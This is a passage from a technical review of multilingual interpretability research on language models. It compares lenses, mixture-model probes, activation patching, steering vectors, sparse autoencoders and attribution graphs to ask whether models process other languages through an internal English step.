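A score of 0.10 is less reassuring than it looks, though, because a mixture model that could not tell the nine languages apart would give each of them 0.11. The published scores imply that the probability left for a word's own language was only about 0.13 at layer 5 of mGPT and 0.20 at layer 10 of BLOOM, so the clouds overlap almost completely in these layers. The models may have a shared space, or the method may have discarded the information that separates the languages.

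When the mixture model was restricted to one language per word, it did better, putting 41% to 93% of each language's words in the right cloud. It assigned less than 5% of any other language's words to English but as many as 35% to Hindi, even though Hindi is an unlikely pivot language for either language model. Shani and Basirat suggest that the Hindi script and its punctuation may be responsible, in which case the method partly measures writing systems.

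Some words were more than ten times as likely under another language's cloud as under their own. Most of these were punctuation marks and proper names. Between English and French, the nouns were mainly loanwords and cognates, such as "club" and "decade". Shared spelling explains these cases better than internal translation does. This is nearly the opposite of what Schut and colleagues found with the logit lens, where the English stage appeared mostly in nouns and verbs.

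Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found evidence that the problem comes from the method's second step. Hidden states tend to be *anisotropic*, meaning they lie in a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions. In several of the 21 models they tested, the average cosine similarity between two random hidden states was 0.99. A few directions can then account for nearly all of the variance, so keeping 98% of the variance may discard almost all of the dimensions.

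Holmström and colleagues' version of the measure was the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own. For every model with a high share, including the BLOOM models with more than a billion parameters, they had kept only two dimensions, out of as many as 5,120, at the layer where the share peaked. They then trained simple classifiers to identify the language of each hidden state. In the affected layers, classifiers given only the two remaining dimensions did no better than chance, while those given only the discarded dimensions were right 96–99% of the time. The hidden states therefore still encoded the language, but in dimensions that the mixture model did not use.

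The method can also miss sharing that exists. XGLM, a model trained on 30 languages, spreads its variance over thousands of dimensions, and the method gave it nearly the same score as the mainly English OPT. Another measure, which uses every dimension, checks how often the five nearest neighbours of each token's hidden state come from other languages. It gave XGLM 0.44 and OPT 0.15. It was also the best predictor of whether a model fine-tuned on English examples could do the same tasks in other languages, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the 21 models. But it can't show whether English is at the centre, because it only measures how much the languages mix.

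### Three probes on the same hidden states

mGPT and BLOOM were trained on a smaller share of English text than Llama-2 (about 30% for BLOOM), so Shani and Basirat's results could differ from Wendler and colleagues' because of the models, the method or both. To separate these explanations, Bayazit and colleagues applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a mixture model to the same hidden states. They used up to 12 models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and up to 27 languages.

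Besides the tasks with one-word answers, they used 882 exam questions in ten non-English languages. At each layer, they read the hidden states at five positions starting from the middle of the question. They used the two lenses to generate short continuations from the intermediate layer, then ran a language identification program on them. The mixture model gave language probabilities directly. They fitted the tuned lenses on separate web text with equal amounts of each of the 27 languages, so that the lenses would not favour any language from the start.

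Each probe yields a probability for every candidate language. Bayazit and colleagues summarise these with entropy and three other measures:

- *Dominance* is the highest probability that the probe gives to any language. Unlike the dominance score of Shani and Basirat, it does not depend on which language that is.
- *Pivot rate* is the share of prompts for which the most probable language differs from the language of the task.
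- *Agreement* is the share of prompts for which two probes have the same most probable language.

Suppose that for a question in French, the logit lens gives English 50%, French 30% and Spanish 20%, while the mixture model gives French 70%. The dominance, or the leading language's share, is 0.5 for the lens and 0.7 for the mixture model. The two methods disagree on whether the prompt is a pivot, because only the lens puts a language other than French first. A pivot may mean little, since 34% for English and 33% for French would also count as one. In part of the study, the researchers therefore counted only pivots where the leading language had at least 60%.

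The probes' results differed most for English. The logit lens gave English a high probability on the exam questions, considerably higher than in the tasks that counted only the known answers. The tuned lens moved probability to the language of the task, and Bayazit and colleagues suspect, as Wendler and colleagues did, that it partly replaces the intermediate evidence with the final output. The mixture model also favoured the task language, especially from halfway to three quarters of the way through the network. In Llama-3.1, for instance, the logit lens still gave English a high probability at that depth, while the mixture model already favoured the language of the question. The gap was smaller in the most multilingual models.

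The probes also placed the changes at different depths. The mixture model often showed languages mixing in early layers, while the lenses' readings mostly changed in much later ones. The two kinds of probe agreed little throughout training in the two models with public checkpoints. For a given model and probe, the curves had much the same shape whether the questions were about the arts, social science or the natural sciences, so the disagreement isn't specific to one kind of text.

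The mixture model does not disprove the English phase. The researchers fitted its clouds to text in each language, so it mainly detects whether a hidden state carries the marks of, for example, French text. A state in the middle of a French question can carry those marks and also represent its concepts in a form close to English tokens. The early mixing may also be partly an artefact, because Bayazit and colleagues kept 98% of the variance, as Shani and Basirat did. Holmström and colleagues did not test the same models, so it is unclear how many of them lose their language information when the remaining variance is discarded.

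The mixture model also detected some English. In Aya-23, the number of prompts whose hidden states lay closest to the English cloud rose sharply and then fell, and Llama-2 showed pivots both to English and to other languages. These results don't depend on the unembedding, so the lean toward English can't come entirely from the output rows, at least in these two models.

Bayazit and colleagues can't say which probe is right, because there is no ground truth for a model's internal language and they did not change any hidden states to see how the output changed. They also tested only one probe that compares whole hidden states.

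### Newer readouts

The *Jacobian lens*, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in 2026, tries to correct the logit lens without training anything to match the output. It starts from small changes. If the hidden state at one layer changes slightly, the final hidden states at that position and later ones change as well. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this response. The method averages it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer, and then decodes as usual:

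$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $U$ is the unembedding. If $J_\ell$ changed nothing, this would be the ordinary logit lens. The two agree closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens gives readable results earlier.

One test prompt asks Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). In the intermediate layers, the lens shows the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer 大. The researchers then swapped the parts of the hidden state that correspond to "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer", and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 大 to 长 ("long"). The model therefore uses the content that decodes as English to choose a Chinese word, so that content is not just a by-product of the lens.

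This doesn't make that content an English word. The lens names a direction after the token that the direction makes more likely on average over the 1,000 prompts, which are drawn from text similar to pretraining data. If most of those prompts are in English, a language-neutral direction for largeness will mostly make the model write "big", so the lens will label it "big". Swapping it for a language-neutral direction for length would also change the Chinese answer to 长. The experiment therefore fits all three hypotheses, but it rules out the possibility that the English reading is unrelated to what the model does.

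The same work also suggests that the readable part of a hidden state can matter even when token energy is low. This part, which a small set of Jacobian lens directions could reconstruct, never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. The researchers tested its effect on 90 factual prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. When they replaced only the readable part of the model's representation of that step with the readable part of another concept, the answer changed to match in 61% of cases, compared with 28% when they swapped the much larger remainder. If Llama-2 is similar, the readable part of a middle-layer state could be small and still strongly affect the output.

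*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) also applies the Jacobian lens to a multilingual question, using it to find which words a direction in the hidden states makes the model more or less likely to produce. Any English words among them would be open to the same doubt as "big".

*The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose a writing system, still uses the logit lens but draws limited conclusions from it. It applies the lens only to the last ten layers, where word fragments in Latin letters become legible. It treats these fragments as evidence of what can be decoded, not as direct evidence of what causes the output.

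Another option is to check the lens against an intervention. Qian and Scherrer did this on Gemma-3-4B, using the same prompts for the lens and for *activation patching*, which copies a hidden state from one run into another to see what information it carries. When the model was about to translate English into Nynorsk, the lens gave Latin-script tokens a steady 50% up to layer 15, then 56% at layer 16 and 94% by layer 19. Chinese characters, like the Cyrillic letters in the Russian case, did not rise until layer 24. Patching mostly placed these changes at the same layers. That supports the lens as a guide to when the model settles on a script, at least from layer 16 onwards. Because the sentences to be translated were all in English, the result is weaker evidence about whether a model would pass through English on its own.

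## Swapping, averaging and steering hidden states across languages

Decoding a hidden state can't show whether the later layers use what it contains. To find out, researchers change the state while the model is running and see how the answer changes. The most direct way to do this is activation patching, which needs a source prompt and a target prompt:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the hidden state at one position after layer $j$.
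2. Run the model on the target prompt, and after layer $j$ overwrite the state at the chosen position with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the answer with the one the model gives without the patch.

If the new answer matches the source prompt in some respect, such as its language, the saved state carried that information in a form the later layers could use. If the answer stays the same, the state may not have contained the information yet, or the later layers may have read it again from other positions.

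### Patching one translation prompt into another

Dumas and colleagues used translation prompts like the "fleur" example, with five solved translations before the word in question. In one pair, the source prompt asks Llama-2-7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt asks it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the state at the last position, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs. The answer depended on the layer:

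| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | What the patch changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (Chinese for "lemon") | Nothing |
| About 12–16 | "limone" (Italian for "lemon") | The language |
| About 16–31 | "libro" (Italian for "book") | The language and the concept |

In the middle row, the copied state encodes Italian but not yet "book". The model takes the concept from the French word in the target prompt and wrongly expresses it in Italian. So in this task, the output language reaches the last position a few layers before the concept does.

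A control experiment explains the first row. Dumas and colleagues built source prompts that paired random words in random languages, so there was no task to infer. Patching from these prompts up to layer 11 also did no harm. Up to that layer, the state at the quotation mark seems to encode only that an answer should follow.

The middle row was less pronounced in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, where the two steps seem to overlap more.

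### Averaging a concept over five languages

Two explanations fit these results. Under the first, concept and language are independent, and the hidden state for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is a sum:

$$z_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

Under the first explanation, the model identifies the output language and the concept, and then needs only one decoding procedure for each output language. Under the second explanation, concept and language are entangled. The model can't split its representation of the German word for "book" into "book" and "German", so it needs a separate procedure for each pair of languages. Translating among ten languages would then require 90 procedures instead of 10.

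The first experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a patch at the last position never produced the source concept in the target language (here, "book" in Chinese). Dumas and colleagues then patched the word being translated instead. They replaced the hidden state at its last token at layer $j$ and every later layer, because the concept reaches the last position over several layers (roughly 16 to 20). Llama-2 answered with the Chinese word for "book" as long as the patch began no later than layer 15. This result fits both explanations, since an entangled model could translate from German instead of French.

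The next experiment does separate them. Instead of one source prompt, Dumas and colleagues used several with the same concept, and patched in the average of their states. If the additive formula is right, the average over $k$ input languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C,\ell_i} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

The concept part is intact and only the language part is blurred, so the model should still be able to translate the concept. An entangled model would get a mixture that none of its procedures for particular language pairs can handle well.

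The five input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the target prompt still asked for a translation from French to Chinese. Averaging the hidden states from the source prompts worked better than using the state from a single one. The same improvement appeared in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen and Aya-23.

Averaging over five prompts with the same language pair but different solved examples didn't help, so the benefit comes from averaging over several languages. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, in which the other languages correct the error if the model misreads the word in one language.

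Llama-2 can also use an averaged state to write a definition, not just a one-word answer. When the state was patched into a prompt that asks for a definition, the model's definitions were about as close to the dictionary's as those it wrote when prompted with the word itself, or closer. It could write them in English even when none of the source prompts contained any English.

### What the average can't rule out

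The test is good evidence against entanglement but weak evidence about the role of English. Suppose every middle-layer state also contains the same shift $a$ towards English output tokens. The average would then contain $z_C + a$, because averaging preserves a shift that all the states share. Translation would work just as well, so the test doesn't distinguish an English-anchored space from a neutral one.

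The averaging result also doesn't rule out the lexical pivot, under which the five states would be nearly identical anyway. The lexical pivot is consistent with the improvement too, since averaging four correct internal translations with a wrong one would reduce the wrong one's effect.

The choice of languages is also a flaw, because Chinese was both an input language and the language of the answer. A fifth of the average therefore came from a hidden state at the word the model had to produce. The concepts were easy too, since they came from a list of 200 picturable things such as "book" and "lemon". Words for these things have nearly the same meaning across languages, so a model has little reason to represent them differently in each one.

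Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) fix several of these problems in *When Meanings Meet*. They tested 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for mainly European languages, on 398 nouns from a word list with human translations. The nouns were not chosen for being easy to picture. Their average excluded English and both languages of the target prompt, so for French to English it covered all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right, because a correct first token can lead to a wrong word, such as "organizer" instead of "organ".

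For most language pairs, patching in the average gave the right word at least as often as an ordinary translation prompt, even early in training. This is stronger evidence for shared concepts than the original experiment. However, how well a language fits the shared space depends on how much text in that language the model saw in training. English made up half of EuroLLM's text for most of training, so leaving English out of the average doesn't rule out an internal English step.

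Körner and colleagues also checked the answers by hand and found that some of the apparent improvement wasn't better translation. French "femme" can mean "woman" or "wife". The unpatched model answers "woman", which is reasonable, but the expected answer in the word list is "wife". Polish has separate words for the two, so a state that includes Polish can show which meaning is intended. Similarly, French "coin" means "corner", but the unpatched model copies it as if it were the English word. The average comes from languages that don't spell the word that way, so there is nothing to copy. In such cases, the average helps by adding information that the French word alone doesn't provide.

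### Steering with English words

Patching replaces the whole hidden state, whereas *steering* adds a vector to it, usually the difference between the hidden states for two contrasting inputs. Researchers can use steering to test whether a direction taken from English text has the same effect when the model processes input that isn't English.

Wu and colleagues tried to steer the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text. They ran the words "Good" and "Bad" through a Llama model, subtracted one hidden state from the other at layer 17, multiplied the difference by 5, and added it at the same layer while the model continued 1,000 openings in each language. For comparison, they did the same with "Bueno" and "Malo" in Spanish and with 好 and 坏 in Chinese.

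The English vectors worked about as well as those from the text's own language, and sometimes better. On Llama-2, the average sentiment score of Spanish text was 0.144 without steering, 0.143 when steered towards negative sentiment with Spanish words, and 0.097 when steered with English words. English vectors also did little damage to the text. In one of the Chinese conditions, the Chinese vector raised the average perplexity (a measure, computed with another model, of how unnatural the text is) from 15 to 546, with huge variation between runs, while the English vector left it at 14.

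But each language has only one pair of words, and some pairs may be better than others. "Bueno" at the start of a Spanish sentence often just means "well". *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses whole word lists instead. When the models wrote English, multilingual lists scored almost the same as English-only lists (94.3 vs. 95.0 on Gemma-3, 45.1 vs. 44.5 on Qwen-3, and 65.8 vs. 66.4 on Llama-3.2). Adding other languages therefore didn't weaken the direction, much as averaging over languages didn't harm the concept in translation.

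Wu and colleagues found that English words can also steer input that isn't in any human language:

- **Arithmetic.** In sums such as "4=1+3", they added the difference between the states for two English number words, so that the model would write a number one smaller than the right one. In up to more than 90% of 846 sums, the model wrote the smaller number and then corrected the total, as in "4=1+2+1".
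- **Code.** Python's "range" function accepts either an end point alone or a start and an end. Adding the difference between the unembedding rows for "start" and "end" made Llama-2 write the version with two arguments in up to 67% of 159 cases.
- **Images.** They showed Chameleon, a model that handles images and text, a picture with two colours, and replaced the hidden states for one of them with a vector made from English colour words. At the best layer, the model reported the new colour, and still named the other one correctly, more than 80% of the time.

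The arithmetic result is the most convincing because the added "+1" shows that the model accounted for the smaller number when it continued the sum. A vector that only made one token more likely would not obviously do this. The image experiment includes a similar check, since a general push towards the word "red" would have affected the answers about both colours.

The code and image experiments also address the doubt about the logit lens. The vectors came from the rows the model uses to score English output words, and the middle layers processed them as meaningful content. So the closeness of middle-layer states to English tokens matters for what the model does. But Wu and colleagues didn't test Spanish or Chinese number words, or Chinese colour words. If those worked equally well, the results would show that middle-layer states are close to words in general, not to English in particular.

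### English vectors against vectors from the text's own language

Schut and colleagues compared source languages more systematically. They used the same four models as in their logit lens study, with 72 target words and five languages. For each word they computed a topic vector, the difference between the hidden states for sentences containing the word and those for a contrasting set. To steer a Dutch sentence towards "animal", for example, they added an "animal" vector from one of the five languages, plus a second vector that pushes the output towards Dutch. They counted the steering as successful if the sentence contained the target word and did not break down into stuttering or nonsense.

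English topic vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. This is hard to reconcile with a separate space for each language, where a Dutch vector should work best on Dutch text. Schut and colleagues also take it as evidence against a universal space, where vectors from all languages should work about equally well.

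That second inference is weaker, because the English vectors could just be better. The models have seen far more English, and they split English words into fewer pieces. In Llama-3.1, the study's English words average 1.39 tokens and the Dutch ones 2.09. A model may therefore represent the topic of an English sentence more clearly, even if the space is not biased towards any language. Körner and colleagues similarly use English copying prompts as a strong baseline because they expect a mostly English model to have well-defined representations of English words.

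The scoring could also favour English. Some target words, such as "water", are spelled the same in English and Dutch, so the English vector can produce the Dutch answer directly. And unless Schut and colleagues first scaled the vectors to equal length, multiplying them all by the same number would steer more strongly towards any language with longer vectors.

The advantage of English may also depend on what is being steered. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) tests steering directions for kinds of figurative language in 408 combinations of model, language and category. Directions from another language raised the average success rate from 12.1% to 20.4%. They matched or beat directions from the text's own language in many English, Spanish and German settings, but did consistently worse for Bengali and generally worse for Chinese and Italian. The comparison covers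 several source languages, so it doesn't directly test English vectors, but it shows that a language's own direction can capture something that directions from other languages miss. This seems plausible for figures of speech, which vary more between languages than a concept like "animal" does.

### How both results can hold

The two findings seem to conflict. Averaging suggests that a concept is the same in every language, but steering suggests that a vector's source language matters. Schut and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A model may encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when generating text. Alternatively, the results may differ because the tasks do, since a translation prompt has one right answer, whereas an open-ended sentence can continue in many ways.

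There is a simpler possibility. Suppose each topic vector is the sum of a part that all languages share and a part specific to its own language:

$$v_\ell = v_{\text{shared}} + p_\ell$$

Schut and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between topic vectors for the same word in different languages. If the vectors have equal length, and each is the sum of a shared part and a language-specific part, all at right angles to one another, then the shared part accounts for about 80% of each vector's squared length. Averaging five vectors partly cancels the language-specific parts, reducing their contribution from 0.2 to 0.2/5 = 0.04. The shared part then accounts for 0.8/0.84, or about 95%, of the average's squared length.

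Averaging can therefore improve a representation even though the individual vectors aren't language-neutral. A language whose vectors had a smaller language-specific part would also steer better than the others. If English vectors were 95% shared, a single English vector would be as good as the average of five others. These numbers are only an illustration, and Dumas and colleagues averaged whole states, not topic vectors, but the example shows that one kind of representation could explain both findings.

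This account doesn't explain why English would be closer to the shared part. English text may give a cleaner signal in a neutral space, or the shared part itself may lean towards English. One test would be to steer with an average of several non-English vectors, scaled to the same length as the English one. If the space is neutral, the average should come to work as well as the English vector as more languages are added. If the English vector still worked better, a lean towards English in the shared part would be the better explanation.

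### Recalling facts in different languages

In translation, the model only has to express a given concept in another language, but in factual recall it also has to find the answer. Schut and colleagues studied factual recall with *causal tracing*, a form of patching within a single prompt. They gave a model a prompt such as "The capital of Canada is" and added random noise to the input vectors for "Canada" until the model could no longer answer "Ottawa". They then restored the original hidden state at one position and layer at a time, and measured how much of the probability of "Ottawa" came back.

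In all four models, the states that mattered most were in similar layers for English, German, Dutch and French. One group was in the middle layers over the country's name, and another was in later layers, where the model probably retrieves the capital. That could still be true of a model with separate facts for each language, as long as it stored them at similar depths. So Schut and colleagues also mixed the hidden states for the same question in two languages:

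$$h = \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

If both states are the sum of "Ottawa" and a language part, every mixture still contains all of "Ottawa". The models kept answering correctly, generally with an accuracy between those for the two languages. The language of the answer changed, and all four models had the strongest tendency to answer in English. These results fit the additive formula but also show a preference for English output, which could come from the last layers instead of the shared space.

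Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, used patching to find out when each part of a factual question reaches the last position. They tested EuroLLM-9B, XGLM-7.5B and mT5, always copying a state from an English prompt. For example:

| English source prompt | Target prompt | Informative answer | What the copied state contains |
|---|---|---|---|
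| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin" | The relation (capital of), but not yet the answer |
| "France's capital is" | The Spanish for "The official language of France is" | "París", in Spanish | The relation, but not yet the output language |
| "France's capital is" | The Spanish for "The capital of Germany is" | "Berlin", in English | The relation and the output language, but not yet the answer |

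In EuroLLM and XGLM, information about the relation arrives first, in the middle layers, followed by the output language just before the model retrieves the answer. In mT5, both arrive at about the same depth. This model processes the prompt with an encoder and generates the answer with a decoder. Every decoder layer can access the encoder's final output, so the model has less need to gather the information in stages.

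Both groups describe this order as the opposite of the one in translation, where the language comes before the concept. But the two studies don't compare quite the same things. The relation "capital of" specifies what the model should do with a country, just as the examples in a translation prompt specify what it should do with a word. In both cases the output language is present before the specific answer ("Berlin" or "lemon"). The difference is that "capital of", unlike "translate into Italian", can be separated from the language of the answer. Fierro and colleagues accordingly interpret the state at the last position as an instruction that the model then applies to the subject.

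An English instruction works on a subject in another language, so the models must represent subjects in a largely shared way. For some languages, patching in the English state for the relation made the correct answer more probable than it was with the model's original state. This resembles English's advantage in steering, but every patch came from English, so another source language, such as Russian, might have helped just as much.

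A related finding is compatible with an English step. Fierro and colleagues checked at each layer whether the attention output or the feed-forward output already decoded as the final answer. The answer usually appeared first in the attention output in English, but in the feed-forward output in most other languages. One possible reason is that attention retrieves a version of the answer that isn't yet in the right language, and the feed-forward networks then convert it. The check would miss the retrieval step because it detects only the final word.

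In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that language models answer questions in other languages by recalling the answer through a mechanism centred on English and then translating it back from English. Intervening on this process raised accuracy by over 35 percent for the weakest language, so the models must have had knowledge they were failing to use. These results are the strongest causal evidence for something close to the lexical pivot, at least for facts. But a model could fail in the same way if it retrieved a concept that was merely close to English and then failed to express it in the target language.

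### Changing only the output language

If language and content are separable, it should also be possible to change the language without changing the content. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tests vectors that represent a language instead of a topic. Vectors computed on a reasoning task about sentence pairs raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 73.6% to 77.0%, slightly more than vectors computed on the mathematics problems themselves did. The vectors therefore seem to encode something largely independent of the task.

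Unlike with topic vectors, a language's own vector usually worked best. Across 12 languages, average accuracy was 65.9% with the language's own vector, 63.6% with the nearest other language's and 62.1% with the most distant language's. The additive formula predicts this contrast, because $z_\ell$, unlike $z_C$, should differ between languages. The differences are small, though, and random vectors reached 62.4%.

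Tamo and colleagues found a similar separation by retraining part of Qwen-3-32B. They first gave the model exam questions in various languages. Its accuracy rose from 52% with prompts entirely in one language to 60% with instructions in English, but the share of answers in the right language fell from 45% to 8%. They then retrained only the last few layers, which contain 3–5% of the parameters. This raised the share to over 98% without lowering accuracy, almost the same result as retraining the whole model.

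The last layers can therefore learn to express an answer in the right language without any change to the layers that compute it. They would need to do this whether the middle layers supplied a language-neutral concept or an English word, so the success of the retraining isn't evidence for one over the other.

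## Features and circuits shared between languages

Patching and steering act on a whole hidden state or on the difference between two hidden states. They can show that later layers work with a state from another language, but not which parts of the state the languages share. To identify those parts, researchers break hidden states down into *features* and trace how features in one layer activate features in later layers.

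### Splitting a hidden state into features

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) mention a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons.

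A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that looks for better parts. It learns a dictionary of directions, typically tens of thousands, and rewrites each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, v_i + \epsilon$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is the part the dictionary doesn't reproduce. Training reduces $\epsilon$ while keeping the number of active features small. For the French word "livres", the sum might consist mainly of a feature for books, one for plurals and one for French text. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active.

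Qian and Scherrer point out that interventions on features cannot reveal what is in the remainder $\epsilon$, so a study's findings apply only to the part of the hidden state that its dictionary reproduces. If $\epsilon$ is 30% as long as the hidden state, it could contain an unnoticed language signal even if every feature were labeled correctly.

### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B to see whether languages share features for grammatical categories such as number, gender and tense. For each language and category, they trained a classifier to predict the category from the hidden states of annotated sentences. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's score and compared the 32 most influential features across languages.

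The lists of most influential features overlapped by up to 50%, which for two languages means about 21 shared features. One feature was on the lists of all 15 languages that inflect for gender. The mainly English Llama and the deliberately multilingual Aya gave similar results for most categories.

The classifiers also depended on the shared features. When the researchers removed every feature listed for at least two languages, average accuracy in Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features had almost the same effect (64%). However, that quarter was chosen partly for how strongly each feature affected the classifiers, not only for how multilingual it was.

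To test whether the model uses these features, Brinkmann and colleagues changed them while Llama was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. Setting a single feature to a high value was often enough to turn a singular into a plural, or the present tense into the past, and rarely affected other grammatical categories. For some categories, one feature wasn't enough. The values also had to be far higher than any that occur naturally, which sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

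These results count against separate spaces for each language. They also count somewhat against the lexical pivot, because English nouns don't have grammatical gender, so an English word in the middle layers couldn't carry it. However, some of the gender features may respond to pronouns, and English does have "he" and "she". The results don't distinguish an English-anchored space from a neutral one. Brinkmann and colleagues think the shared concepts are probably biased towards the way English handles them. Their dictionaries, which they trained mostly on English text, may have the same bias. A dictionary trained on little Turkish is unlikely to learn features that only Turkish needs, which would make the languages look more alike. They did check that the dictionaries reproduced hidden states well in other languages.

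### From features to circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes the hidden state at one layer. To follow a computation from layer to layer, researchers need to know how features cause one another, which is hard to trace through feed-forward networks because they mix many inputs nonlinearly. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this with *transcoders*. A transcoder takes the same input as a feed-forward network and produces nearly the same output, but it uses a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

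Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

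The first equation computes how active each feature is at layer $\ell$, with JumpReLU setting everything below a threshold to zero. The second adds up what the features from this layer and all earlier ones contribute to the output. With the feed-forward networks swapped for these features, the result is a *replacement model*. The researchers then build an *attribution graph* for one prompt as follows:

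1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others. The replacement model uses these patterns unchanged.
2. Wherever the features fail to reproduce a feed-forward output, add the missing part as an *error node*. The replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. Compute how much each active feature contributes to each later one. If a feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3.
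4. Remove the nodes and connections that hardly affect the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which still account for about 80% of the behaviour.
5. Group features with related meanings by hand, and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

Without error nodes, the replacement model only roughly matches the original model. The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases. Adding error nodes makes the output match exactly, but these nodes have no inputs and no readable meaning, so any computation they carry remains unexplained.

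The graphs show what information attention moved between positions, but not why attention moved it. They omit inactive features, even when the suppression of those features matters. A concept may also be split into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Such splitting could make a concept shared between languages look like several language-specific ones.

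A replacement model can also produce the right output through different steps than the original model. A cross-layer feature can contribute directly to distant layers, so the replacement model could skip an intermediate step that the original takes. If Claude briefly converted a French word into an English one, the graph might show only a direct path from the French word to the concept. The absence of an English step from a graph is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that Claude didn't take one.

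### The opposite of "small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. The prompts for its "opposite of small" example, mentioned earlier, were in English, French and Chinese, and each ended in an opening quotation mark. The three graphs were very similar.

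In the French version, early layers assemble the pieces of "contraire" ("opposite") and activate antonym features that also respond to other languages. Features on "petit" represent small size. At the last position, the antonym features help turn small into large, which activates multilingual features that promote words for "large". Other features track the language using cues such as the French quotation mark, and these make the model write the French word.

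Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 remained in all three graphs after pruning, so most of the features are present in each language but don't always have the same influence. The step from small to large also depends on attention, which the method doesn't explain, so the graphs show that the languages share features used in this step but not how the step works.

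Lindsey and colleagues then tested the three parts of the computation by changing one at a time:

| Part changed | Features replaced | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym features, with synonym features from an English prompt | Last position, middle layers | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Features for small size, with features for heat from an English prompt | The word "small", early layers | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
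| Output language | Features for one language, with those for another | Last position, first few layers | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The answer changed only when the synonym features were about four times as active as on their own prompt, and the researchers set them to six times. The threshold was similar in all three languages. If the features fitted into the English circuit better than the French or Chinese one, English would presumably have needed a smaller increase. Forcing features to such unnatural values makes any intervention less convincing, but the values were equally unnatural in each language.

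The first two experiments took their replacement features only from English prompts, so they don't show whether French features would work as well on an English prompt. If the lexical pivot hypothesis is true, English features should also work in every language. The graphs give a better reason to doubt that hypothesis. If the model literally pivoted through English, it should activate features specific to English words partway through the French computation and then translate into French. Instead, the important features in the middle layers respond to many languages, and the language features join them in parallel. This favours a shared space, unless the graph skips a step.

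### Why English is the default output

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's multilingual features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. To produce a non-English word, the model relies more on additional features, such as one for saying "large" in French.

Suppose the multilingual feature adds 3 to the score of "large" and 1 to the score of "grand" (these numbers are invented). If nothing else has an effect, a softmax over the two words gives "large" a probability of 88%. A French feature that adds 3 to "grand" and subtracts 1 from "large" changes the scores to 4 and 2, which gives "grand" 88%. The multilingual feature is the same in both cases, but English is more likely unless something pushes the model towards French.

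The English quotation mark promotes "large" mostly indirectly. Its features suppress other features that would otherwise lower the score of the English word and raise the scores of words in other languages. For instance, one English quotation-mark feature has its strongest negative connection to a feature that promotes words for "large" in Romance languages. In the invented example, the quotation mark would suppress any activity in the French feature, leaving the default output in place.

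So English is the default in the sense that the shared features lead more directly to English words. The earlier toy calculation assumed this advantage, whereas Lindsey and colleagues observed it in Claude's connections. Their result favours a shared space that is anchored to English, mostly on the output side.

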